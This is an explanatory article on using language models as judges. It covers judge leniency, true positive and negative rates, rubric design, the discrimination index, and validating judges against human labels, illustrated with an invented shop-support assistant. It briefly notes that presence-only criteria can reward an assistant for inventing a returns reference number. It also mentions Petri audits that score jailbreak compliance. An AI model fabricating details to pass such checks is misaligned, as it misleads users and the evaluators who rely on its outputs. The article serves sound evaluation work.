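# LLM-as-a-judge evaluation: shared errors, leniency and what a perfect pass rate means

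## What an LLM judge is and what its verdicts stand for

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that grades the outputs of another model. An engineer sends the judge a prompt containing the output and a description of a good output, then extracts a verdict from the reply. The practice is called "LLM-as-a-judge", and some writers call the judge a grader or an autorater. The graded model can be a bare chatbot, an agent that operates software, or a finished product with a language model inside.

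A judge's prompt usually contains the task (such as a customer's question or an article to summarise), the output to be judged, and a rubric. A rubric is a set of criteria, each a statement that the output either satisfies or does not. Some prompts add a reference answer for comparison. The judge may return a pass or a fail, a number on a scale, or a choice between two outputs, often with a few sentences of explanation.

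LLM judges differ in how many criteria they score per call and what answers they can give. In *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026), a method for training models on judges' scores, the judge receives a whole rubric and returns a 1 or a 0 for each criterion, with a reason. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, the judge receives one criterion per call, with supporting evidence if the criterion concerns a fact, and returns only an integer from 0 to 4. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends also letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide.

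Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the whole process as

$$\mathcal{E} \leftarrow \mathcal{P}_{LLM}(x \oplus C)$$

Here $x$ is the material under evaluation, $C$ is the context (the prompt template and any earlier conversation), and $\oplus$ joins them. $\mathcal{P}_{LLM}$ is the model, which generates text one piece at a time, and $\mathcal{E}$ is the resulting score, label, choice or sentence. By this definition, a verdict is generated text, like the text it grades, and the formula does not guarantee that it is correct. Gu and colleagues therefore give a second definition, for a reliable judge, which adds validation and calibration steps to the same process.

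### Scoring, comparing and checking against a reference

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, set out three kinds of judge, which engineers can also combine. The simplest scores a single output. For the customer-support assistant of an online shop, the prompt might read:

> Below are a customer's question and a support reply. The reply passes if it answers the question and states the shop's returns policy correctly. Give your reason in one sentence, then write PASS or FAIL.

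Many LLM judges are prompted to score each output on a scale such as 1 to 5 or 1 to 10. The number of judgments then grows only in proportion to the number of outputs. However, Zheng and colleagues warn that a single score may miss small differences between two answers, and that absolute scores are likely to shift if the judge model changes.

Pairwise comparison puts two outputs in front of the judge:

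> Below are a customer's question and two support replies, A and B. Which reply answers the question better? Write A, B or TIE.

Pairwise comparison suits ranking models, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from 15 per question with six models to 190 with twenty. The order of the two replies can also change the verdict. A preference for one reply doesn't show that it is good enough to send to a customer, since both may be bad.

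The returns policy appears nowhere in either of those prompts, so the judge has to go by whatever it absorbed in training about returns policies in general. Reference-guided grading supplies what is missing:

> Below are a customer's question, a model answer from a senior support agent, and the assistant's reply. Treat the agent's answer as correct. Write PASS if the assistant's reply gives the customer the same information, and FAIL otherwise.

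Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge on ten maths questions, presenting each pair of answers in both orders. GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials with the default prompt, and in 3 of 20 when the prompt included a reference answer. The researchers had GPT-4 generate the reference answers itself, in a separate step before it was given the answers to judge. Twenty trials is a small sample, but the drop is large, and it required no outside expert.

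### Why judges took over

Before LLM judges, automatic grading of free text mostly meant counting shared words. BLEU, a metric for translations, and ROUGE, a metric for summaries, measure how much a text overlaps with a reference text in words and short phrases. They are fast and perfectly repeatable, but word overlap doesn't reliably track meaning. "You can return the shoes within 30 days" and "You cannot return the shoes within 30 days" differ by one word, while "Send them back any time in the first month" means nearly the same as the first sentence and shares almost no words with it. Many open-ended questions also have no reference text to compare against.

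Gu and colleagues treat assessment by human experts as the gold standard for thoroughness, but it is expensive, hard to scale and not always consistent. An LLM judge can grade thousands of outputs in an afternoon, and because it takes its criteria in ordinary language, a team can change what it tests by rewriting a paragraph. LLM judges don't fully replace people, however. Anthropic advises teams to use ordinary code for anything code can check, such as whether a refund went through, LLM judges for the rest, and people to validate the judges.

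In 2023, Zheng and colleagues named LLM-as-a-judge and, by their account, made the first systematic study of it, though they and others had already tried the approach. They wrote MT-bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories such as writing, maths and coding, and collected answers from six models. Then 58 people, mostly graduate students, voted on which of two answers was better, and GPT-4 did the same. GPT-4 agreed with the human voters on 85% of votes, compared with 81% agreement among the human voters themselves.

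That result is narrower than it sounds, though people have cited it ever since to justify using LLM judges. The 85% excludes ties and cases where GPT-4 reversed its preference when the two answers were swapped. When the researchers included ties and counted those reversals as ties, agreement on first-turn answers fell to 66% between GPT-4 and humans and 63% among humans, where random voting would give 33%. Agreement also ranged from about 70% when the two models were close in quality to nearly 100% when they were far apart. Even where GPT-4 scored answers one at a time, the researchers turned the scores into comparisons before computing agreement. So the study supports using judges to rank chatbots by human preference. It doesn't show whether a judge can tell if a single reply meets a fixed standard, which is what most teams building a pass-or-fail test need to know.

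### Where judges work in 2026

LLM judges were first used to score benchmarks. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 rate every turn of MT-bench from 1 to 10 and reported the average. Open-ended benchmarks still need a judge of some kind because they have no answer key. Researchers also use benchmarks that do have a key to study the judges themselves. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight models grade one another's answers to MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice test, and could check each of some 413,000 verdicts against the known answer.

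Petri, from Anthropic, is a common tool for safety testing. One model, the auditor, holds a long conversation with the model under test and tries to draw out bad behaviour. A judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10, with higher scores for worse behaviour. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) uses a separate rubric for each kind of failure. Its rubric for jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into helping with something harmful) gives 1 for a clear refusal, 5 to 7 for meaningful partial help, and 8 to 10 for concrete help that someone could act on. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the auditor and the judge. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) was more cautious and had three judges, each from a different developer, score every conversation independently.

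Important conclusions can depend on small differences in such scores. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) used Petri to compare ways of editing a model's training data, with 1,500 audits for each. The mean scores ranged from 2.82 to 3.04, so the comparison depends on a difference of about a fifth of a point on one judge's scale.

Companies also run judges on their own products before release. Anthropic gives the example of a test for a support agent that has to refund a frustrated customer. Code checks that the ticket is closed and the refund processed, and a judge decides whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and kept to what the policy lookup returned.

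The use with the most direct effect on models is training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces responses, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards whatever earned more. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the usual form of a reward that comes from a rubric:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, s(c_k, x, y)$$

The judge gives a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $s$ on each criterion $c_k$, and the reward is the sum of those scores weighted by $w_k$. A judge that passes a bad answer in a product test misinforms the team, but in training the same mistake rewards the model for the bad answer many thousands of times.

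### The support example

In an invented example, an online shop's engineers collect 200 replies from its customer-support assistant. Experienced support agents read every reply and mark it pass or fail. Each mark is a human label, meaning a qualified person's pass or fail verdict on an output. The engineers then run an LLM judge over the same replies.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
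| Humans pass (good replies) | 133 | 7 | 140 |
| Humans fail (bad replies) | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| Total | 169 | 31 | 200 |

The reported pass rate is the share of outputs that the judge passes, here 169 of 200, or 84.5%. The true pass rate is the share that human labelers would pass, here 140 of 200, or 70%. A team normally has only the reported rate for most of its outputs, because it uses a judge to avoid having people read them all.

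Two further rates describe the judge rather than the assistant. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of outputs passed by humans that the judge also passes, here 133 of 140, or 95%. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of outputs failed by humans that the judge also fails, here 24 of 60, or 40%. This judge rarely rejects a good reply but passes more than half of the bad ones. A single agreement figure, such as Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond what chance would produce), would not show whether the judge errs more often by passing bad replies or by failing good ones.

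The chance that a passed reply is good is 133 of 169, about 79%. This figure is easy to confuse with the TPR, but it would change if the assistant got better or worse, even with the same judge.

Papers use different terms for these rates and sometimes define them differently, so it helps to check the definitions before copying a number from one paper into another's formula. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the medical terms sensitivity for the TPR and specificity for the TNR. Choi and colleagues use the false-positive rate, which is 100% minus the TNR, or 60% in the support example. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) defines a "positive" as a failure, so its true positive rate corresponds to the TNR in the support example.

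### What a verdict measures

Choi and colleagues insist on treating a judge's verdicts as noisy measurements of correctness, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) places the whole practice among classical measurement-error problems. The quantity of interest is the human label. The verdict is a cheap stand-in for it, much as a screening test stands in for a full diagnosis, and the TPR and TNR describe how the stand-in errs. Lee and colleagues show how those two rates turn the true pass rate into the one that people report. On average,

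$$\text{reported} = \text{TPR} \times \text{true} + (1 - \text{TNR}) \times (1 - \text{true})$$

In the support example, the reported rate is $0.95 \times 0.70 + 0.60 \times 0.30 = 0.665 + 0.180 = 0.845$. Good replies contribute 66.5 percentage points and bad replies contribute the other 18.

These errors do not average out over enough outputs, though the word "noisy" may suggest that they do. If the engineers ran the same judge on 20,000 replies of the same quality, the reported rate would settle near 84.5% and get no closer to 70%. Lee and colleagues describe the extreme case, a judge that passes everything. Its TPR is 100%, its TNR is zero, and every model gets a 100% pass rate.

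Errors in opposite directions can also cancel. The 36 bad replies that the judge passed raise the reported rate and the 7 good ones that it failed lower it, so the judge passed 169 replies when 140 were good, a surplus of 29. A judge with 36 errors each way would report the correct rate of 70% and still be wrong about 72 of the 200 replies.

The "true pass rate" is based on human labels, and people make mistakes. A support agent who misremembers the returns policy may pass a reply that misstates it; if the judge fails that reply, the judge is marked wrong in the table. People also disagree with each other, as the 81% agreement among MT-bench voters shows. When a voter's choice differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed the voter GPT-4's explanation. The voters found it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. These figures don't show whether GPT-4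 had caught real mistakes or its fluent explanations had swayed the voters.

Statistical work on judges mostly sets this difficulty aside. Lee and colleagues assume that the human graders agree, or that a fixed procedure settles their disagreements, and treat the outcome as ground truth. Choi and colleagues do the same in their main analysis but add an extension for imperfect human verification. The assumption works as long as everyone remembers that the human label is a reference standard that a team has agreed to measure against. A TNR of 40% then means the judge failed 40% of the replies that these agents, working from these instructions, had failed.

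The quality of the standard depends heavily on the instructions. Anthropic's practical test of a task is that two domain experts, working separately, should reach the same verdict on it. If one of the shop's agents passes a reply and another fails it, the criteria may well be at fault, and a more accurate judge will not help until somebody rewrites them.

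## Writing criteria that good and bad outputs answer differently

Husain and Shankar (2025) recommend starting from observed failures when writing criteria. If a team lists the qualities of a good support reply (polite, clear, accurate) before its assistant has written one, the list will probably miss mistakes the assistant later makes and include qualities its replies always have. Husain and Shankar's guide, *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals*, grew out of a course for more than 700 engineers and product managers. On their own projects, they spent 60 to 80% of development time on error analysis and evaluation.

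### From observed failures to criteria

Error analysis, in their account, goes roughly as follows:

1. Collect outputs, each with the user's question and whatever the system looked up along the way. Their rule of thumb is at least 100, and more if new kinds of failure keep turning up.
2. Have somebody who knows the subject read each one and write a free-form note on what went wrong. The first mistake is enough to begin with, because it often causes the later ones.
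3. Sort the notes into kinds of failure and count each kind.
4. Fix the failures that have an easy remedy, and write criteria for the frequent ones that persist.

At the online shop, a support agent's notes might describe two kinds of failure, a wrong policy ("says 30 days, but sale items have 14") and a wrong amount ("refund figure includes postage, which we don't refund"). If nobody gave the assistant the rule on sale items, the engineers should add that rule before they build a test for it. LLM judges take a lot of work to maintain, and Husain and Shankar estimate that one needs more than 100 labelled examples and weekly maintenance.

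Counting failures is not enough, because a rare failure can matter more than a common one. If an assistant discloses another customer's address once in 5,000 replies, the evaluation needs a criterion for that, even if the 100 replies the agent reads include no such case.

A language model can help sort the notes, but Husain and Shankar advise people to read the first 30 to 50 outputs themselves and to check the model's groupings afterwards. In their example, users keep complaining about "lag" and the model files the complaints under general "performance issues", so the team never notices that slow replies are a recurring problem.

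Anthropic instead advises building the test first, for abilities the system doesn't have yet, and then improving the system until it passes. Husain and Shankar think this generally creates more problems than it solves, because nobody can anticipate every way a language model will fail. In practice the two positions are closer, since Anthropic also suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks based on real failures, and Husain and Shankar accept an early test for a fixed rule such as never mentioning competitors. A team can write criteria for known requirements on the first day and add others as unforeseen failures appear.

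### Criteria drift

Reading outputs also changes what people think a good output is. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed this in nine practitioners who used LLMs in real products. The practitioners tried a tool called EvalGen on the task of extracting named entities from tweets. A language model in EvalGen proposes criteria and writes several possible checks for each, some in code and some as judge prompts, while the user marks outputs as good or bad. EvalGen then keeps the checks that best match the user's marks.

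Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants, for instance, first failed any output containing an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how often that happened, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Another participant, unsure how to treat hashtags, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they find out what their criteria are by grading.

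Adding a criterion makes the test stricter and catches failures that the old rubric missed. Relaxing "all" to "most" lets outputs pass that would have failed before, so the pass rate rises although the system hasn't improved. The relaxed wording may be more sensible, or the grader may have got used to what the model does. Either way, the team should write down why it changed the wording and regrade the earlier outputs. By contrast, one participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

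The study had only nine participants, who worked for a short time on a task the researchers set, so it can't show how common drift is or whether it stops. Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have settled after another hour or two, because participants were adapting them to the particular outputs they saw. Teachers do much the same when they revise a marking scheme halfway through a pile of essays. If Shankar and colleagues are right, a finished rubric may need revising when a new model or prompt produces failures nobody has seen before. Husain and Shankar recommend reading at least 100 fresh outputs in every review cycle, which they usually see teams set at two to four weeks.

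### Pass or fail, or a scale

Husain and Shankar recommend pass or fail over a scale of 1 to 5. With a scale, graders disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4, they tend to choose the middle when a decision is hard, and a team needs more data to detect a change in the average. However, a scale can record partial success, which a single pass/fail verdict leaves out. In Anthropic's example, a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund has done better than one that fails immediately. Several pass/fail criteria can also record this difference. For example, instead of rating factual accuracy from 1 to 5, a judge can check five expected facts separately and report that the reply contains four.

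The experimental evidence is weaker than the advice. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents an open-source framework for grading with rubrics and a small test set called CHARM-100. The set contains 100 one-turn chatbot conversations, which a language model generated along with their reference labels. Each conversation has six criteria. Factual accuracy is pass/fail, length is an unordered choice, and satisfaction, helpfulness, naturalness and specificity use ordered scales. Some replies are factually wrong but read naturally, so a judge that goes by its overall impression will make mistakes.

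With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, verdicts matched the reference label 87% of the time on factual accuracy, the one pass/fail criterion, and 38 to 58% of the time on the four scales. This comparison favours pass/fail, because random guesses match a two-way label more often than one with several levels. The judge was also within one step of the reference on 85 to 93% of the scale ratings. On Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, naturalness, one of the scales, scored higher than factual accuracy (0.72 against 0.64), though the version of kappa used for scales counts near misses as partial agreement. Rao and Callison-Burch decline to rank the formats, because with only one pass/fail criterion they can't separate the effect of the format from the effect of the subject.

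*Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison. Three judges graded 16 models on 1,000 real chats in Brazilian Portuguese, once with a single score from 1 to 10 and once with about 13 pass/fail criteria per chat. The two judges that differed most gave the same rank to only 7 of the 16 models with the single score, but to 14 with the pass/fail criteria. Because the second method changes both the answer format and the number of questions, the comparison can't show which change raised agreement. The researchers left a comparison with human graders for later.

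The width of a scale may matter too. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), people and models agreed more on a scale of 0 to 5 than on 0 to 10 or 0 to 100, but the experiment didn't test pass/fail grading. For a team testing a product, pass/fail is the better default, mainly because it forces somebody to decide what counts as a pass. A scale makes sense when the degree matters, such as how natural a reply sounds, and each level then needs its own description.

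Separate verdicts also help a team see what to fix. In one of Rao and Callison-Burch's demonstrations with *Autorubric*, a small model reviewed ten scientific papers, a judge graded the reviews on ten pass/fail criteria, and another model rewrote the reviewer's instructions based on the failed criteria. One revision raised the score from 0.47 to 0.85. A second judge, grading new reviews, measured a smaller rise, from 0.58 to 0.74. Both judges used the rubric that guided the revision, so the scores show improvement on those ten criteria but don't establish that the reviews improved in other ways.

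### One criterion per call, or the whole rubric at once

When a judge applies the whole rubric in one call, one verdict may influence the next. Psychologists call the human version the halo effect, in which a rater who likes a candidate's manner also rates the candidate as more competent. To avoid this, Anthropic advises using a separate judge for each dimension of quality, and *Autorubric* sends each criterion in its own call by default.

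Many benchmarks put all the criteria in one prompt to save money. Malaquias Junior and colleagues do this, as does *FinResearchBench II* (Luan, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of financial research reports with an average of 139 candidate criteria per question. Separate calls cost less than the number of requests suggests, according to *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026). That study tested whether cheaper classifier-like models could replace LLM judges. Three LLM judges graded the same 5,003 pairs of output and criterion, both with separate calls and with the whole rubric in one prompt, and the main conclusions held either way. This is somewhat reassuring for teams that send the whole rubric at once, but it doesn't show that individual verdicts stayed the same. A team can check by running both versions on a few dozen labelled outputs. If the verdict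 on the refund amount changes when the criterion on politeness is in the same prompt, the criteria need separate calls.

### General and case-specific criteria

A team can track a general criterion, such as "the reply answers the customer's question", from month to month because it applies to every output. A case-specific criterion, such as "the reply says that sale items must come back within 14 days", applies to only one question but includes the fact the judge needs. Luan et al. and Malaquias Junior et al. both have a model write new criteria for each question. In contrast, the rubric-writing prompt in *SibylSense* (2026) forbids facts specific to one question so that the rubric can be reused for later ones.

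Husain and Shankar object to the most general criteria, such as the ready-made scores for "helpfulness" or "coherence" that come with evaluation software. These measure qualities that may have nothing to do with how a particular product fails, and a good score creates false confidence. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) requires that a judge be able to assess each criterion in isolation, without outside context or specialist knowledge, which also favors specific criteria over general ones. "States the policy correctly" breaks that rule unless the prompt contains the policy. A template usually solves this by keeping the wording the same for every reply while software fills in the policy and the amount from the order record.

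Even then, the judge will sometimes lack the information it needs and have to answer "Unknown". *Autorubric* has an equivalent verdict and lets the user choose how to count it, which can change the score considerably. If the judge passes 40 replies, fails 5 and can't assess another 5, the pass rate is 89% without the unknowns and 80% if they count as failures. A report should therefore give the number of unknowns next to the pass rate. If most of them come from one criterion, the prompt for that criterion is probably missing a record.

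### Rewriting "the reply is helpful"

Suppose a customer asks whether she can return shoes that she bought in the sale, and how much she would get back. "The reply is helpful" leaves the judge to decide what help would consist of. A checkable version might be:

> 1. The reply says whether the customer can return the shoes.
> 2. The reply cites the policy for this order: sale items, within 14 days of delivery.
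> 3. The reply states the refund as £42.50.
> 4. The reply explains how to start a return.
> 5. The reply promises nothing that the attached policy rules out.

Each criterion covers one thing, so a failure points to a particular fault. The fifth is what *Rubrics as Rewards* calls a pitfall, a criterion that names a likely or dangerous error. None of the criteria prescribes how the assistant should reach its answer. Anthropic found that tests that require a fixed sequence of steps are brittle, because agents often find valid approaches that the designers didn't foresee.

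*Rubricon* (2026), a method for generating and refining rubrics, includes a useful check for wording called the "negative test". The writer considers whether an output could satisfy the criterion and still be wrong about the main question. "The reply mentions the returns policy" fails because a reply can mention the policy and misstate it. The fourth criterion above also fails, since a reply can clearly explain how to return shoes that the shop won't take back. *Rubricon* drops criteria that fail or gives them only a minor weight.

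Criteria that check only whether a detail is present can also favour made-up answers over honest ones. Under the criterion "The reply gives a returns reference number", an assistant passes if it invents a number and fails if it admits that the number doesn't exist yet.

### Testing a criterion on outputs of known quality

A clear and relevant criterion can still be useless for telling good outputs from bad ones. To test whether a criterion is useful, a team needs outputs that people have already ranked and two simple statistics.

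The pass proportion $p$ is the share of outputs that pass the criterion. Its variance, $p(1-p)$, measures how much the verdicts differ across outputs. The variance is greatest, at 0.25, when half the outputs pass, and is zero when all pass or all fail.

Variance isn't enough, because verdicts can differ for no good reason. "The reply uses the customer's first name" might pass half of the good replies and half of the bad ones. The discrimination index therefore compares the two groups:

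$$D = p_{\text{better}} - p_{\text{worse}}$$

Here $p_{\text{better}}$ and $p_{\text{worse}}$ are the shares of better and worse outputs that pass. A discriminating criterion has a $D$ well above zero, while the first-name criterion has a $D of zero. A negative $D$ means that worse outputs pass more often, so the criterion may be worded backwards. If the two groups are the same size, $D$ can't exceed $2(1-p)$, so a criterion that 95% of outputs pass has a $D$ of at most 0.10. At $p = 1$ both $D$ and the variance are zero.

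Suppose the shop compares two versions of its assistant, A and B, on 50 replies each, and its support agents clearly prefer A.

| Criterion | A passes | B passes | $p$ | $p(1-p)$ | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | 50 | 50 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| In English | 50 | 50 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Cites the right policy | 45 | 20 | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| States the right amount | 40 | 15 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
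| Mean score, all four | 92.5% | 67.5% | | | |
| Mean score, last two | 85% | 35% | | | |

A is ahead with or without the first two criteria. What they change is the level. If the shop requires a score of 60% before release, B clears the bar with four criteria and falls far short with two, although its replies are the same and most of them get the policy and the amount wrong. In general, if a system scores $s$ on $k$ equally weighted criteria, adding $m$ criteria that everything passes turns the score into

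$$s' = \frac{ks + m}{k + m}$$

Adding eleven criteria that every reply passes would raise B from 35% to 90% if the score is an average across criteria. If a reply must satisfy every criterion to pass, the extra criteria don't change the pass rate.

Dropping the two criteria doubles the gap between A and B, from 25 points to 50, but the comparison is no more certain, because the discarded criteria contributed no variation and the sampling error therefore doubles too. With 50 replies per version, the $D$ of 0.50 for citing the policy has a standard error of about 0.08 and a plausible range of 0.34 to 0.66. With ten replies per version, the range would be about 0.14 to 0.86, which is too wide to conclude much from.

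Judge errors can also cause a low $D$. If the judge can't recognise a misquoted policy, it will pass nearly every reply, and the criterion will look useless even if people could use it to tell good replies from bad ones. Before deleting a criterion, somebody should read a few of the worst outputs that passed it.

### Ranking systems as a skilled person would

The same comparison can test a whole evaluation. Andrew Ng set two conditions in *We Iterate on Models. We Can Iterate on Evals, Too* (2025). If a skilled human judge finds system A significantly better than system B, the evaluation should give A a significantly higher score. If the two perform about equally well, their scores should be similar. When the scores for a pair of systems break either condition, Ng treats the evaluation as wrong and adjusts it. He is willing to start with as few as five examples, and to drop any that don't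 distinguish one version from another because they are too easy or too hard.

The second condition is needed because a criterion can meet the first without separating good outputs from bad ones. Suppose system A always uses bullet points, system B never does, and customers don't care. A criterion about bullet points would have the highest possible variance and would give two equally good systems very different scores.

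Both versions of the shop's rubric pass Ng's test because each scores A well above B. The test checks only ranking, so it doesn't detect that two easy criteria have raised B above a fixed threshold. Ng's test is enough for a team that uses scores to choose between versions of a system, but a team deciding whether a system is good enough also has to examine the absolute scores.

### Item information

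Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, treats discrimination as something that depends on who is taking the test. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, apply its two-parameter model to rubrics:

$$P(\theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}, \qquad I(\theta) = a^2\,P(\theta)\,\bigl(1 - P(\theta)\bigr)$$

$P(\theta)$ is the chance that a system of ability $\theta$ satisfies the criterion. The difficulty $b$ is the ability at which that chance is one half, and $a$ is how steeply the chance rises with ability. The item information $I(\theta)$ is how much the criterion helps to estimate the ability of such a system, and it contains the same $P(1-P)$ as the variance. With $a = 1$, a criterion gives 0.25 units of information about a system that passes it half the time, and about 0.05 about one that passes it 95% of the time. So as an assistant improves,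 a criterion that used to be informative gradually stops being informative.

Chen and colleagues assign zero information to any criterion that gets the same answer from every system, and choose from the rest a set that covers the range of abilities. On one group of financial questions, they needed 49 criteria instead of 131 to reproduce the ranking to the accuracy they had set. They also warn that testing only a few systems gives a poor estimate of $a$ for each criterion. A team with two or three versions of one product will do better with $D$.

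### Filtering rubrics in practice

Models that write rubrics often include criteria that every output passes. Luan and colleagues had models write 14,450 criteria for 104 questions from users of a financial research service, and collected reports on each question from ten commercial products. They kept 3,687 criteria on which three LLM judges agreed about every report. Of those, 1,087 did not separate the products. All ten reports met 1,056 of them, and none met the other 31.

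Removing the 1,087 criteria lowered every published score. Kimi, the leading product, fell from 70.0% to 58.6%, and Perplexity, in last place, fell from 44.3% to 22.2%. The gap between them grew from 25.6 points to 36.4. The ranking of the ten products stayed the same, but this isn't evidence that the filter works. Every product had passed the same 1,056 of the removed criteria and failed the other 31, so removing them couldn't have changed the order. Luan and colleagues also ran a better test, in which they chose the criteria using only seven of the products and then ranked all ten. Over all 120 ways of choosing seven, the correlation with the original ranking averaged 0.98 and never fell below 0.89.

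*Prosa* filters for more faults. Malaquias Junior and colleagues removed criteria that all 16 models passed or all 16 failed, and criteria whose verdict changed when the same judge graded them again. They also removed criteria that the two best models failed and the worst one passed, a rough check for negative discrimination. This filtering removed 4,512 of 12,920 criteria (35%) and widened the average gap between neighbouring models by 47%. Again, most of that increase comes from dividing by fewer criteria. The gaps would have widened by 54% if every removed criterion had given all the models the same verdict.

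After the filtering, all three judges agreed on 83.8% of verdicts, down from 87.6%. Judges agree most easily about criteria that everything passes, so a rubric with many of them can make the judges look more consistent than they are. The check for reversed criteria is flawed because the same judges' scores determine what counts as "best" and "worst". If all three judges shared a wrong idea of quality, the filter could remove the criteria that contradicted it. Ng's test avoids this problem because it requires human rankings, which don't depend on the judges' scores.

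Other methods aim for criteria that separate responses while a model is writing the rubric. The *SibylSense* prompt shows the model pairs of preferred and rejected responses and tells it to avoid criteria that both satisfy. *GenRubric* (2026) trains a rubric-writing model with a reward that grows as the scores of different responses spread out. It also treats two criteria as redundant if they give the same verdicts on every sampled response, as "polite" and "in English" do in the shop's table. However, a large spread doesn't guarantee that the better responses score higher, and two criteria that agree on one sample can disagree on the next.

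Deletion can leave too few criteria when all the outputs are acceptable and pass every basic one. In that case, *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) calls for more demanding criteria that check how well an output uses an element, not just whether it is present. For the shop, "cites the right policy" might become "explains why the 14-day limit applies to this customer's order".

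### When to keep a criterion that always passes

A criterion with a $D$ of zero today may fail after the next update. "The reply contains no other customer's personal details" should pass every time, and the shop would want to know at once if it didn't. Such a criterion is worth keeping as a safeguard when a failure would be serious and a change to the model, the prompt or the data could plausibly cause one. "In English" may qualify if the shop is about to switch models, and a few lines of code can check it without a judge.

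A safeguard also has to be able to catch bad outputs. The team can check this by adding planted failures, which are outputs known to be bad, to the test. Here they might include a rude reply, a reply in French and one with a stranger's address. If the judge passes the rude reply, the 100 passes for politeness in the table don't show that the replies were polite.

Safeguards belong outside the average, because inside it they raise the level. The simplest arrangement is to report them separately and to block a release if any of them fails. Rao and Callison-Burch's *Autorubric* offers another, which turns the safeguard into a penalty. For a rubric with at least one positive weight, the score is

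$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i > 0} w_i}$$

with results below 0 or above 1 cut off at those limits. Here $v_i$ is 1 if the output meets criterion $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_i$ is the weight, which is negative for a fault. The denominator adds up only the positive weights, so a fault that never occurs leaves the score alone. Suppose that "cites the right policy" and "states the right amount" have a weight of 1 each and "the reply is rude" has a weight of −1. A and B then score 85% and 35%, the same as on the two discriminating criteria alone. A rude reply that gets both the policy and the amount right scores 50%.

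## Comparing the judge with human labels

A criterion that separates good replies from bad ones when a support agent applies it may not do so when an LLM judge applies it. A team can check this by having people and the judge grade the same outputs, then counting the cases where their verdicts differ.

### Drawing and labelling the sample

At the online shop the work might go as follows:

1. The engineers draw replies at random from the kind the judge will have to grade, which means replies to real customers rather than to questions the engineers made up.
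2. A support agent marks each reply pass or fail. The agent works from the criteria in the judge's prompt, has the same policy and order record to hand, and doesn't see the judge's verdict.
3. The engineers set some of the labelled replies aside before anyone starts to improve the judge's prompt.
4. They revise the prompt on the rest, run the judge once on the replies they set aside, and fill in the two-by-two table from those verdicts.

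The agent has to label without seeing the judge's verdicts because a fluent explanation can sway people, as GPT-4's explanations may have swayed some MT-bench voters. Labels from people who had seen the verdicts would make the judge look more accurate than it is.

Step 3 matters because some of the agreement with the labels gained by rewording the prompt won't carry over to new replies. A guide in The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, describes the risk as a judge memorising answers, which can literally happen if the prompt contains labelled replies as examples. Husain and Shankar (2026), in *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, recommend splitting the labels into three parts: 10 to 20% for examples that may go into the prompt, 40 to 45% for revising it, and 40 to 45% for one final test. *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps*, another practitioners' guide, suggests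 75% for revising and 25% for the test. With 200 labels and the shop's failure rate, that would leave 50 test replies, about 15 of them bad. The 200 replies in the support example are all test replies, so the shop would have labelled others for the prompt.

### How many labels, and of which outputs

Husain and Shankar advise labelling 100 to 200 examples for each kind of failure, with 30 to 50 passes and 30 to 50 failures in both the revising set and the test set where possible. However, 100 examples are too few to provide even 30 of each in both sets. If the test set holds 45% of the examples, including 30 passes and 30 failures in it requires at least 133 examples in total, and including 50 of each requires at least 222.

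Bad replies are usually scarcer than good ones, and their number determines how precisely a team knows the TNR. At the shop, where 30% of replies are bad, 100 random replies contain about 30 bad ones. If only 5% were bad, the agent would have to read about 600 replies to find 30, and another 600 for the revising set. With the shop's 60 bad replies, a measured TNR of 40% has a plausible range of about 28 to 52%. With 30 the range is 22 to 58%, and with 10 it is 10 to 70%. Adding more good replies doesn't narrow the range.

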